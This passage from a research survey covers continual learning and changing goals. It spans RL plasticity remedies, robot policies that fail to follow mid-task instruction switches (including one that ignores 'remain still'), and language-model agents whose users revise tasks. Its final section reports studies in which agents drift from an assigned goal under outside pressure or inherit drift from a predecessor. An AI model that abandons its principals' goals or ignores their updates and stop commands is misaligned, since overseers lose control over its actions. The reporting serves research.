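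Chua and colleagues found that preserving old knowledge can matter more than restoring plasticity. They trained simulated bodies to walk or run while each body's mass drifted over time. Their method stores successor features, the predictions of future events described earlier, in a chain of fast and slow copies. The fastest copy learns from experience, and each copy also moves towards its neighbours. If a weight in the fast copy jumps from 0 to 1, one update might pull it back to 0.9 and move the same weight in the slower copy from 0 to 0.01. The slower copy helps to undo temporary changes but gradually follows lasting ones.

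With severe drift, this method did better than resets, elastic weight consolidation, and the same chain applied to ordinary action values. Larger standard networks still did worse. When the mass changed only slightly, stabilising the ordinary action values worked best. The mass usually followed a noisy wave that returned to earlier values, which makes old knowledge useful again, but the method also helped when the drift didn't repeat. Chua and colleagues measured rewards, not plasticity, so the resets may have restored the ability to learn but erased too much knowledge.

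In their other environment, the agent first had to reach a green box and avoid a yellow one, and later had to reach the yellow box and avoid the green one, while the floor became more or less slippery. Methods that preserved old knowledge again did better than a reset, but the goal and the dynamics changed in the same experiment.

*Plasticine* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with more than 13 remedies, offers a cleaner test. In one of its sequences, a simulated dog has to stand, then walk, run and trot, which changes the reward but not the body. The benchmark also includes game sequences in which a new level appears every two million steps.

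| Experiment | Does the goal change? | Do the dynamics change? |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Young, mazes | Yes | No |
| Abbas and colleagues, sequence of games | Yes | Yes |
| Abbas and colleagues, modes of one game | Mostly no | Yes |
| Lyle and colleagues, single Atari games | No | No |
| Bordne and Biedenkapp, noisy control | No | No |
| Chua and colleagues, simulated bodies | No | Yes |
| Chua and colleagues, slippery rooms | Yes | Yes |
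| Yuan and colleagues, simulated dog | Yes | No |

Most of the evidence on remedies therefore comes from experiments in which the goal stayed the same or other things changed with it.

### Supplying the goal as an input

Giving the agent its goal as an input removes interference, because the agent no longer has to learn one response for opposite goals. Kessler and colleagues likewise name conditioning on the task as an alternative to separate heads.

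The agent can still forget, because all its goals share the same weights. Suppose the corridor policy goes right whenever (g − s) + b is above zero, and b is 0 after the first stage. The second stage contains only goals to the agent's left. Lowering b makes a left move more likely in every training episode, so training might push it down to −4. If the agent is now in cell 5 and its command is "8", the sum is 3 − 4 = −1 and it goes left, an error that training didn't correct because the second stage had no goals to the right.

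*CRL-VLA* (2026) analyses this problem for robot policies. In its theorem, the possible loss on old goals depends on how much the policy changes in the old task's states and how sensitive the old rewards are to such changes. The loss also includes a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 when γ = 0.9 and 10,000 when γ = 0.99, so it can be especially large for long tasks. The theorem suggests that smaller policy changes should cause less forgetting. *RL's Razor* (2025) supports this with experiments on language models and simulated robots. Reinforcement learning changed a model's behaviour less than supervised learning did for the same improvement on a new task, and the size of the change predicted how much the model forgot.

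In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of sequential training with the goal as an input. They used reinforcement learning to train a pretrained vision-language-action policy on one LIBERO task after another. The policy received an instruction for each task but could not return to earlier tasks. The table compares its success rate with that of a policy trained on all the tasks together. The last column shows the average drop in success on earlier tasks.

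| LIBERO suite | Before training | After training in sequence | After training together | Forgetting (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 56.9% | 81.2% | 85.8% | 0.3 |
| Object | 55.6% | 93.2% | 95.7% | 1.0 |
| Long | 83.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% | −2.4 |

The policy forgot almost nothing, and on the long tasks it improved at earlier ones. Success on tasks outside the training sequence rose by 3 to 6 points. Elastic weight consolidation, which is meant to prevent forgetting, reached only 66.1% on the Spatial suite because it made new tasks harder to learn. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) also reports that such policies forget little.

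The instruction can't be the whole explanation, because forgetting increased significantly when Hu and colleagues removed any one of three other components: the large pretrained model, reinforcement learning on the policy's own recent attempts, and low-rank adaptation. Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers instead of a million.

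Hu and colleagues' policy may have distinguished its old tasks by their scenes rather than by its instructions, since Lian and colleagues' policy did well on these same three suites without any instructions. LIBERO's Goal suite, where the scene doesn't reveal the task, would be a better test of whether the instruction prevents forgetting.

How much a goal input helps preserve plasticity depends partly on whether changing targets or changing inputs cause most of the loss, which is disputed. Without a goal input, the correct value for cell 7 changes when the goal does. With one, (7, 8) always has a value of 0.9 and (7, 2) always has a value of 0.59, so a new goal brings new inputs but doesn't change the correct values for the old ones. This should help a lot if changing targets cause most of the loss, but may help little if changing inputs do. Even with a goal input, the network's training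 targets will still move, because they depend on value estimates that change as it learns.

A goal input also lets a designer train an agent on many goals at once instead of in stages. *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning Enables Parameter Scaling* (2025) found almost no sign of plasticity loss in large networks trained on 50 tasks, whereas networks trained on ten had more inactive units. But in *One Model for All Tasks* (2025), an agent trained on eight Atari games together did well at Pong, while its performance at Seaquest improved and then collapsed. The paper attributes this partly to easier games dominating the updates. Atari games differ in much more than their goals, so this result may not apply to an agent learning many goals in one environment.

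A designer who trains in stages can also keep more than one policy. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) trains agents on a repeating cycle of grid-world tasks and gives them a description of each mission. It keeps an archive of earlier policies, so an agent returning to a task can start from one that suits that task.

Adding a command might not remove old preferences either. In Brown and Young's mazes with only one object, the agent could go to that object and ignore a command such as "black cross", like the robot arm at the two tables. The command would matter only if the designer put both crosses in the same maze and sometimes asked for each. None of these studies trains the same network on the same sequence of goals with and without a goal input, so the size of its benefit is unknown.

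## Robots whose instruction changes mid-task

Suppose a robot arm stands between a cup and a ball. A user says "put the cup on the shelf" and, once the arm has picked up the cup, changes the instruction to "put the ball on the shelf". Replacing the goal may not be enough to change what the arm does next. In principle it should be, because the policy π(a | s, g) chooses each action from the current state and goal. But this argument has four premises, and each can fail when the arm is already holding the cup.

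| Premise | The arm holding the cup |
|---|---|
| Training covered this pairing of state and goal | Demonstrations of "ball" start with an empty gripper, so none shows what to do with a cup in it |
| The policy has no memory of the old task | Some policies store earlier images, and even without them the cup in the gripper shows what the arm was doing |
| The policy has not committed to a sequence of actions | VLA policies usually predict a *chunk* of several movements at once, so the arm may keep lifting the cup for a moment |
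| The robot can undo what it has done | It can put the cup down, but it can't recover coffee it has spilled |

Stored memory can strongly affect whether a robot changes course. *MOON* (2026) tests policies that navigate by following instructions. Just after they stray from the route, an expert would nearly always turn, going straight on in only 2% of cases. The policies went straight on in 48% of cases with their stored history and in 11% after the researchers cleared it. A history from another scene had about the same overall effect, so the effect didn't simply come from a record of where the policies had been going. The instruction never changed in these tests, but a robot with such a memory might also carry on with a task that its user has cancelled.

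### How often robots follow a switch

In *Heed*, Yardımcı (2026) tested two VLA policies on 12 ordered pairs of tasks from LIBERO's Goal suite. The instruction changed after 40% or 70% of the median time for the first task. With a fixed instruction, π0.5 succeeded in 561 of 630 episodes. After a switch, it completed the new task in 18 of 2,160. GR00T N1.7 completed the new task in 96 of 2,160, and in 44 of those it finished the old task first. The table shows the outcomes of 1,080 episodes for each policy and switch time.

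| Outcome | GR00T N1.7, switch at 40% | GR00T N1.7, switch at 70% | π0.5, switch at 40% | π0.5, switch at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the new task | 60 | 36 | 9 | 9 |
| Completed only the old task | 541 | 786 | 288 | 343 |
| Completed neither | 479 | 258 | 783 | 728 |

GR00T N1.7 most often carried on with the old task, while π0.5 usually finished neither. A further test of GR00T N1.7 used 360 episodes per switch time. The policy completed only the new task in 123 episodes when the switch came at 10% of the usual time, in 15 when it came at 25%, and in none when it came at 85%.

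In *DeRail*, Hong, Feng and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, LIBERO-Goal-Switch, to test all 90 ordered pairs of the Goal suite's ten tasks, running each pair once at each of four switch times. At the switch, they discarded any queued actions and stored context so that neither could carry the old task forward. Success rates were still lower when the switch came later.

| Policy | Switch at step 10 | Step 15 | Step 20 | Step 25 |
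|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 41% | 22% | 12% | 12% |
| π0 | 72% | 32% | 30% | 13% |
| π0.5 | 90% | 73% | 52% | 34% |
| Fast-WAM | 82% | 57% | 33% | 20% |
| LingBot-VA | 94% | 82% | 68% | 59% |

The last two are world-action models, which build on learned predictions of how a scene will change. Over five random seeds, π0.5's score at step 25 ranged from 28% to 37%, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

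A robot can fail to follow a changed instruction before it has picked anything up. In *Escaping the instruction black hole of vision-language-action policies via optimal-transport wormholes* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues used a scene with two identical bowls, one on a stove and one on a cabinet. The instructions differed only in which bowl to fetch. π0.5 followed all 40 switches at the start of the episode, 18 of 40 at step 10 and 2 of 40 at step 15. The gripper typically closed on a bowl only at about step 40 or 50.

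A robot may keep moving even after it is told to stop. Hong and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT extra training on 100 examples of keeping still in response to "remain still", then gave it that instruction in the middle of ten different tasks. In all 50 attempts, the gripper was more than 10 cm from its position at the switch 100 steps later. A robot with such a policy needs a stop mechanism that bypasses the policy.

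Some robots do switch to the new instruction. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) describes one whose target changed when its gripper was close to the old object or had begun to grasp it. The arm moved briefly towards the old object, then turned and grasped the new one. Earlier, weaker versions of the model had often carried on with the old task.

### Rolling back or returning to a familiar state

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SwitchVLA*, train a policy to deal with the old task before it starts the new one. The policy receives the previous and current instructions, the camera images, and its own last estimate of whether the gripper was touching something. It predicts its next movements together with one of three modes:

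| Mode | When it applies | Movements the policy learns to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | The instruction matches the task under way | The next movements in the demonstration |
| Roll back | The instruction has changed and the gripper is touching an object | The demonstration's previous movements, in reverse |
| Advance | The instruction has changed and the gripper is touching nothing | A direct path to the new task's usual starting pose |

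The arm holding the cup would retrace its path, put the cup back and let go, then move to the starting pose for the ball. All the training examples come from ordinary demonstrations. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, labels when the gripper is touching an object, and the final labels agreed with human checks about 81% of the time.

On nine pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks, SwitchVLA succeeded in 51% of switches made while the gripper was touching an object, compared with 8% for π0 and 11% for OpenVLA-OFT. At two workstations with physical robots, it succeeded in 95% and 97% of such switches, while π0 succeeded in none. Rolling back works only if the robot's actions are reversible, since reversing a pouring movement doesn't return the coffee to the cup.

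Causeway, by contrast, leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Causeway*, use the term *task island* for a state from which a policy can't begin a task that it performs reliably from the usual start. Their method returns the robot to a *re-entry pose*, which comes from demonstrations of the new task:

1. If the gripper holds the wrong object, steer the policy to open it.
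2. Find the direction u from the gripper to the re-entry pose.
3. Calculate which small change to the policy's internal activity would most increase its movement in that direction, and add that change.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the gripper is close to the pose, then let the policy carry out the new task unaided.

Step 3 increases J = ā · u, where ā is the total movement in the predicted chunk. If the pose is directly to the right and the policy would move 2 cm left, J is −2. The gradient of J shows how to change the internal activity so that the movement turns to the right. Similar calculations correct the gripper's orientation.

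The main test covered 71 ordered pairs of LIBERO-Goal tasks involving different objects. The instruction changed at step 30, at step 60 or after the first task was complete. Average success rose from 26% to 62% for π0.5, from 3% to 65% for OpenVLA-OFT, and from 10% to 48% for GR00T N1.5. A physical arm running π0.5 switched tasks successfully in 33 of 35 attempts when the instruction changed just before a grasp, up from 5.

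An ordinary controller can also move the arm to a suitable pose. With OpenVLA-OFT, one that followed a hand-designed path reached 74%, compared with 65% for Causeway. Causeway's advantage is that it needs no separate controller, but each chunk takes about two and a half times as long to compute while the steering is active.

Wormhole, a method from Li, Liu and colleagues, uses a scripted controller to move the arm to a state from partway through the approach in earlier successful runs of the new task. In the two-bowl scene, when π0.5 had already started towards the wrong bowl, this raised its success rate from 1% to 93%. Simply returning the arm to its initial pose raised it to 90%.

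### Steering away from the old task

*Counterfactual action steering*, the method in *DeRail*, also works without retraining. Like counterfactual action guidance, it exaggerates the difference between predicted actions, but it compares the new instruction with those for competing tasks instead of with no instruction:

a = a_new + λ Σ (1/dₕ)(a_new − aₕ)

Here aₕ is the action for a competing task h, dₕ is the distance from the gripper to nearby points in that task's demonstrations, and λ sets the overall strength. The method steers away only from tasks with demonstrations close to the gripper, and it steers more strongly the closer they are.

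The correction doesn't apply to the gripper's opening and closing, so an arm holding the cup will release it only if the policy already does so under the new instruction. The method also has no difference to amplify when the policy predicts the same movement for the new task and the competing tasks.

On LIBERO-Goal-Switch, steering raised π0.5's success rate from 34% to 44% when the instruction changed at step 25. In 80 attempts with a physical arm and two coloured blocks, it raised π0's successes from 22 to 52. Hong and colleagues also retrained π0.5 on its successful steered attempts. After two rounds, the policy followed 38% of switches at step 60 without steering, up from 18%, although the training examples came only from switches at steps 25 and 40.

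### Rewarding the current instruction

Heed proposes to change the policy through reinforcement learning, with the reward

r = r_task + 0.5 r_obey

The obedience term, r_obey, is 1 when the robot fulfils the current instruction. The task term, r_task, is 1 if the last instruction is fulfilled at the end. If the user switches from the cup to the ball, the robot gets a reward of 1.5 for putting the ball on the shelf and none for putting the cup there. Because the instruction changes within one scene, the robot can't tell from the image alone which outcome will be rewarded. This approach needs a way to judge success but no demonstrations of how to switch.

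Training may also have to correct value estimates made before the switch, as with the corridor agent whose user might withdraw its goal.

Heed's other component is a written memory. About once a second, the policy's vision-language model would write notes on elapsed time, counts and the positions of objects. These notes could help with an instruction like "stop, put it back", because the current image doesn't show where the cup came from. But they are useful only if the policy acts on text, so Yardımcı combines them with the obedience reward.

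The paper does not report a policy trained with this reward, so the reward's benefit remains a hypothesis. Preliminary tests of the notes gave mixed results. The best prompt produced a correct description of the task's state for 34 of 60 images. Adding a 500-token note with no useful content cut one GR00T N1.7 policy's successes from 82 to 33 out of 100. A version trained with such notes in its input succeeded 88 times, so a policy can learn to tolerate them.

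### Momentum, unfamiliar states or weak use of language

Each of the three main diagnoses leads to a different prediction. If momentum from the old trajectory is the problem, a robot that starts at rest in the same position should succeed. If the state is unfamiliar, moving the robot to a familiar state should help. If the policy makes little use of language, it should have trouble choosing between tasks whenever the scene allows more than one.

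The best test of momentum is a second benchmark by Hong and colleagues, CALVIN-Custom-Switch. It places a stationary robot partway along the path of one task, with no earlier movement or queued actions, and gives it only the instruction for another task. π0.5 still succeeded in only 23% of episodes from early positions, 6% from middle ones and 1% from late ones, so the failure does not require momentum. Discarding the queued actions in the two-bowl scene also made little difference, with success staying at 5% or below. But *CALVIN-MAX* (2026) notes that queued actions are only one way the past can affect the robot's behavior, since the arm is already moving and the policy may remember earlier images.

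There is strong evidence that the robot's state matters. When Wang, Feng and colleagues placed OpenVLA-OFT's gripper at a pose from the new task's demonstrations, success at step 30 rose from 5% to 95%. When they did the same after the first task was complete, success reached only 49%, partly because that task had changed the scene. These results support the explanation that the state is unfamiliar, but they don't show that the policy has started using the new instruction, because a gripper next to the ball may pick it up whatever the instruction is.

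Returning the arm to its initial pose in the two-bowl scene is more informative, because from there the image doesn't show which bowl the user wants. π0.5 scored 90% from that pose, so it must have used the instruction. The policy can therefore use language, but whether it does depends on the state.

Li, Liu and colleagues explain this by applying the argument about the red and blue mats to the middle of a task. In ordinary demonstrations, the instruction is always "cup" when the arm is already moving towards the cup, so a policy can ignore the instruction from then on and fit the data just as well. The same feature of the training data therefore causes both unfamiliar combinations and weak use of language.

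Their measurements fit this account. By step 10, a linear probe could identify π0.5's task from image features alone with 100% accuracy. At the start, changing the instruction produced 93% of the change in movement needed for the new task. By step 20, it produced only 1%, although the network's attention to the instruction had hardly fallen. Artificially increasing that attention barely helped. Hong and colleagues found a similar loss in the part of π0.5 that generates actions. As the gripper approached a wine bottle, the differences between four instructions barely shrank in the language part of the network, but they shrank by about 84% at the first step of action generation.

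Whether a robot follows a new instruction also depends on what the instruction changes. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 followed 12 of 48 switches to a different object at step 20. When the new instruction kept the same object but changed its destination, it followed all 48 switches up to step 40. An arm's movement toward a bowl shows which object it will pick up but not where it will put it, so the instruction still affects the destination.

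Training on switches can restore the response to language. Li, Liu and colleagues used a scripted controller to produce 596 successful episodes, most with a switch. Training π0.5 on these episodes by ordinary imitation raised its success in the two-bowl scene from 1% to 88%. In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) generated movements that connect one task's states to another's. On a physical robot, this raised success after a switch from 33% to 73%. Both datasets add new states as well as contrasting instructions, so the gains don't show which addition mattered more. In simulation, Chen, Tian and colleagues found that short examples of contrasting actions helped, but complete paths to the new task helped more.

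### Why the scores don't give a ranking

Policies tested without any remedy score very differently from one study to the next. The table shows how often π0.5, tested this way, completed the new task on LIBERO-Goal.

| Study | Ordered task pairs | Time of switch | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardımcı | 12 | 40% or 70% of the first task's median time | 0.8% |
| Li, Liu and colleagues | 6, with different objects | Step 20; step 40 | 25%; 15% |
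| Wang, Feng and colleagues | 71, with different objects | Step 30; step 60; after the first task | 30%; 23%; 25% |
| Chen, Tian and colleagues | 90 | Points sampled during the first task | 40% |
| Hong and colleagues | 90 | Step 10; step 25 | 90%; 34% |

The choice of pairs and switch times probably explains much of this spread, and the fine-tuned copies of π0.5 may also differ. A 30-point improvement in one study can't be compared directly with a 10-point improvement in another.

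Results for the same kind of remedy can also vary widely with the test. On CALVIN-Custom-Switch, a simple version of counterfactual steering that compared the new instruction only with the old one raised π0's success from 7% to 35%. Li, Liu and colleagues tried a closely related method with π0.5 in the two-bowl scene, where success after the policy had started towards the wrong bowl reached only 11%. The method worked in up to 9 of 20 attempts at step 12 but in at most 1 of 20 at each later step, when the new instruction had a weaker effect to amplify.

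The studies also differ on what a robot should do with the object it is holding. Causeway and Wormhole open the gripper, and the attempt succeeds under LIBERO's rules if the robot then completes the new task. Li, Zhao and colleagues also require the robot to deal with the old object properly, so dropping it counts as a failure. Their stricter rule lowers the scores of policies that never learned to put things back, but it is closer to what a user would want if the arm were holding a full cup of coffee.

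## Language-model agents whose user revises the task

When a user changes a robot's instruction, a program usually replaces the old sentence with the new one. A language-model agent works from its *context*, the text it reads before each response, which normally includes the whole conversation and a record of its own actions. The context therefore contains both the old request and the new one, and may not state the current goal in any single sentence. The agent has to work out which requirements still hold before it can act.

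### Additions, deletions and replacements

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as a set of requirements, G, which a user can change in three ways. The table shows an example of each, using a hotel request.

| Change | Rule | Example | Requirements now in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | G | A hotel in Lyon for two nights, under €150 a night | Lyon, two nights, under €150 |
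| Addition of g | G ∪ {g} | It must accept dogs | Lyon, two nights, under €150, dogs |
| Deletion of g | G \ {g} | The price limit no longer matters | Lyon, two nights, dogs |
| Replacement of g by g′ | (G \ {g}) ∪ {g′} | Three nights instead of two | Lyon, three nights, dogs |

Deleting a requirement is hard because the agent must also revisit the decisions it based on that requirement. If the agent rejected an otherwise suitable hotel because it cost €170, that hotel becomes acceptable again once the user withdraws the price limit. An agent that deletes the limit but keeps its old shortlist will still leave the hotel out. Zhang and colleagues use the term *intent drift* for failures in which superseded requirements still influence the agent's answer or actions.

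### Performance after many revisions

Zhang and colleagues built IntentFlux, a benchmark that turns tasks with existing graders, such as programming exercises, maths problems and database queries, into long conversations. Each conversation includes some wrong or unnecessary requirements. A simulated user gradually corrects them until the task matches the original, then asks for the answer without restating the task. The original grader can therefore score the answer. The researchers kept an unnecessary requirement only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict.

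One study tested eight models on 125 tasks. The models completely solved 58–64% of the tasks when a single message gave the final version, but only 18–26% after the heaviest revisions. Four of the models are shown here.

| Model | Single message | Few revisions | More revisions | Most revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 32% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 26% | 22% |
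| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64% | 45% | 31% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 24% | 18% |

The single-message scores are better than they appear. Of the 125 tasks, 42 ask for a description or summary, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never earned full marks on these in either format. It completely solved 79 of the other 83 tasks in the single-message format and 33 in the other format.

To test whether long conversations are hard for a model even when the task never changes, Zhang and colleagues built a control with the same number of turns as the conversations with revisions and messages of similar length. The first message states the final task, and later ones confirm that nothing has changed. With Qwen3.5-122B, the average score, which includes partial credit, was 0.778 for a single message, 0.734 for the control and 0.469 for the conversations with revisions. Extra turns alone therefore explain only a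 small part of the overall loss. In maths, however, the score fell from 0.952 to 0.667 in the control and was no lower with revisions.

The control doesn't isolate the effect of outdated requirements, because it also states the whole task at once, while the other conversations spread it over many messages. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) found in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* that spreading a task out can lower accuracy even when its details don't change. When users disclosed the details in stages, GPT 5.5's accuracy fell from 65% to 46% on search tasks, but only from 99% to 96% on maths problems.

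The errors also suggest more than one cause. Zhang and colleagues found that agents in failed attempts often did leave out a deleted requirement. In function-calling tasks, a common error was to put a replacement value in the wrong place, as if the hotel agent had changed the number of guests to three instead of the number of nights.

### Keeping a list of current requirements

If the difficulty lies in working out which requirements hold, it should help to do that separately. StateForge, also by Zhang and colleagues, adds a second model, called a tracker, to an existing agent:

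1. After each user message, the tracker updates a list of the requirements in force.
2. It removes deleted or replaced requirements, together with any conclusions that depended on them, such as the rejection of the €170 hotel.
3. A program inserts the list just before the user's latest message, where the agent reads it along with the full conversation.
4. A final check compares the answer with the requested format and can make the agent try again.

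The table shows average scores for Qwen3.5-122B on conversations with a medium number of revisions. The scores come from a separate run, so the first row doesn't match the 0.469 above.

| Help for the agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.367 |
| A running summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| A compacted history | 0.392 |
| StateForge | 0.467 |
| The true final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final task alone, in a single message | 0.778 |

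Summaries helped little, perhaps because a summary can keep both an old value and its replacement. StateForge did better, but the structured list may not be the reason. In a rerun, a simple recap with the same number of model calls and a similar amount of text scored 0.441 and StateForge scored 0.428, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Replacing the tracker's list with the true requirements raises the agent's score from 0.467 to 0.549, a difference that the tracker's mistakes can account for. Even with a perfect list, the agent scores 0.229 below its single-message score. It receives the list only for its final answer, when its context still contains every outdated value and everything it wrote in response to them. This earlier text evidently still affects the answer, even though the agent knows the current task.

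Tack and colleagues also distinguish tracking a request from acting on it. GPT 5.1 correctly stated the current request 96% of the time after a user had changed two details of a maths problem, and 82% of the time after two switches to a different but related task. On database queries with such switches, restating the exact request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it achieved when given the request in a single message.

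Restating the full request can sometimes recover all the partial credit an agent loses when the user revises a task. Zhang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-122B use tools in simulated services such as food delivery and travel booking. Its partial-credit score was 0.697 with a fixed request and 0.594 with revisions, but 0.720 when the user repeated the complete final request after revising it. A user who has changed several details could therefore benefit from restating the whole request, though the researchers tested only one model and found no improvement in complete solutions.

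The tracker can be much smaller than the agent. One with 9 billion weights did about as well as one with 122 billion, and with a 2-billion-weight tracker, training raised the score from 0.266 to 0.445. Zhang and colleagues also trained a 35-billion-weight agent to keep track of requirements in its own reasoning. Its score rose from 0.296 to 0.461 on revised tasks but fell from 0.745 to 0.718 on unchanged ones.

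### Updates in the middle of a web task

In these conversations, the agent does most of its work after the user's last revision. If it is already using a website, its actions have also changed the page, so a new answer based on the earlier version of the page will be wrong.

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent comparing walking and driving times to a university. After the agent has filled in a starting point and requested a route, the user adds that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In a failed attempt, the agent acknowledges the message but leaves the old address in the "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong trip. In a successful attempt, it changes the address and recalculates the route before answering.

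The InterruptBench benchmark has 165 tasks in which the user revises the request, set on websites modeled on real ones, including a shop, a forum and a map. A program first records how many actions the agent takes on the initial request. It then replays the attempt and delivers an update after 60% of those actions. The results for Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest of the six models tested, show how much each kind of update affects performance.

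| Update | Success without the update | Success with the update |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 13% | 55% |
| Replacement | 2% | 54% |
| Deletion | 30% | 52% |

An agent that isn't told the user has replaced a detail of the task almost always fails, because it is pursuing the wrong detail. If it isn't told that the user has deleted a detail, it can still succeed if its answer happens to satisfy both versions of the request. Most of the successes came within ten actions of the update.

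The benchmark doesn't include a baseline in which the agent has the complete request from the start, so some of the remaining failures may come from the difficulty of the websites rather than the interruption. The evidence on timing is also weak. Opus 4.5 did somewhat better when the update came late, and Zou and colleagues conclude that weaker models do worse. But their results for two of those models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, are identical at three of the four update times, which suggests a copying error.

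### Measuring recovery

*AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures three delays after a customer changes goals in a customer-service conversation. Unlike a final success rate, these delays show whether an agent noticed the change late or noticed it at once and then struggled. Suppose a bank customer who has been reviewing transactions decides at turn 10 to dispute a charge. If the agent acknowledges the new goal at turn 12, first uses a relevant tool at turn 13 and completes the dispute at turn 15, the delays are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

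Their main measure, the recovery rate, uses only the first of these. An agent counts as recovering if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a person. In airline tasks with changing goals, three models from 2024 and 2025 ranked differently by recovery rate than by an overall task score that combines actions, policy compliance and communication.

| Model | Recovery rate | Task score |
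|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92% | 60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 40% |

GPT-4o acknowledged new goals most often but performed worse on the tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. An agent can acknowledge a change without carrying it out, as the web agent did when it left the old address in place.

### Matched continuations of a programming task

If an agent fails after an update, it might have failed anyway. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Shift*, deal with this by continuing the same attempt twice:

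1. An agent starts work on a programming task in an existing codebase.
2. After a set number of actions, a program saves its files, conversation and tools.
3. One copy of the agent continues from this point undisturbed. Another continues after a change.
4. Automatic checks compare each result with the requirements that apply to it.

The benchmark has 120 scenarios, and the change can come at nine different times in each. All 17 systems tested did worse after changes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of changed ones. It succeeded in both continuations in 20.34% of pairs, so it also succeeded after the change in only about 30% of the pairs where it succeeded without one. In about 4% of pairs, it succeeded only after the change. Chance may explain many of these, because a model can act differently each time it continues from the same saved state.

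These averages cover 12 types of change, only three of which concern the requirements. The table shows how often a system succeeded in both continuations.

| What changes | Types | Example | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The workspace | 7 | A colleague edits the code, or a tool stops accepting the old commands | 0% for every system when a tool or session changed; 63.5% for Kimi-K3 when the user had edited the code |
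| The evidence | 2 | A test result describes an earlier version of the code | 0% for every system when the evidence was out of date |
| The requirements | 3 | The user reveals a constraint, corrects a mistake or revises the goal | For a newly revealed constraint, 0% for 13 systems and at most 16.2% |

Even among the three types in the last row, only a revised goal changes what the user wants. A revealed constraint has applied all along, and a correction points out an error in how the agent understood or carried out an unchanged goal.

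In one revised-goal case, the agent works on a program that looks for duplicated code. The user first asks it to turn the check off when a certain setting is zero, then adds that the program must not even read the files when that happens. GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the program from reading the files, but another part of the program still computed similarities, so the attempt failed. The undisturbed copy also failed, both here and in the other revised-goal case that Huang and colleagues describe in detail, so neither case shows that the revision caused the failure.

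The scoring is also strict. In one correction, a reviewer wanted an item to appear in a particular place in a list. GPT-5.6 Sol put it there but failed because it had also edited a test file outside the permitted area. Changed continuations also have to pass checks that undisturbed ones do not, such as whether the agent looked at the current state before editing anything. These extra checks may explain part of the drop from 67% to 25%, and not every failure means that the agent ignored its user.

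Huang and colleagues tried to help five of the weaker systems by announcing the change, showing them the current state and removing the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the rate of success in both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points, to between 11% and 18%. Removing the old conversation added the largest gain in four of the five systems. This fits the StateForge result, in which an agent with a perfect list still did badly while the old conversation remained. But an agent that loses its history may also lose requirements that still hold, unless something else preserves them.

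### Drifting from a goal that nobody changed

An agent can also change its goal when it should keep it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions at the start of the context, set a goal such as minimising carbon emissions. The agent then received news articles and emails that favoured profit but did not tell it to change its goal.

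The researchers measured *goal drift* by comparing the agent's behavior under this pressure with its behavior in a run without it. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into low-emission companies without the pressure but only 60% with it, its drift score is 0.2. All four models drifted to some extent, though a more emphatic system prompt greatly reduced the effect.

Drift was worse when the agents had to switch goals themselves. In a second test, the system prompt told them to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64. The agents were generally better at buying the right new shares than at selling the old ones. The web agent made a similar mistake when it accepted a new starting point but left the old one in the form.

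Experiments by Arike and colleagues suggest that agents drift because they imitate the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. When the researchers filled the profit-seeking phase with meaningless replies from the agent, drift rose with the number of replies. When they replaced the phase with one meaningless message of the same length, most drift scores were much lower, so distance from the system prompt is not the main cause.

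Newer models resist direct pressure much better. In Menon, Saebo and colleagues' *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), every model except GPT-4o mini kept almost perfectly to its assigned goal for 30 rounds of the investment simulation. But when the newer models took over from a GPT-4o mini agent that had already drifted, several continued to drift. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

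Some agents recognised the right goal but did not fully act on it. After taking over from an agent that had failed to return to its main goal, they invested new money correctly but kept the old, unsuitable shares. Menon and colleagues found less inherited drift in a simulated emergency room, where the agent only had to put patients in order. The effect therefore depends on the task. Each experiment used only five or ten runs per model.

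### Who may change the task

To avoid both kinds of failure, an agent has to judge who is asking for a change. It should obey "Put the environment before profit" when this is a revised instruction from the fund's owner, but treat it as information when it is a complaint from an outsider.

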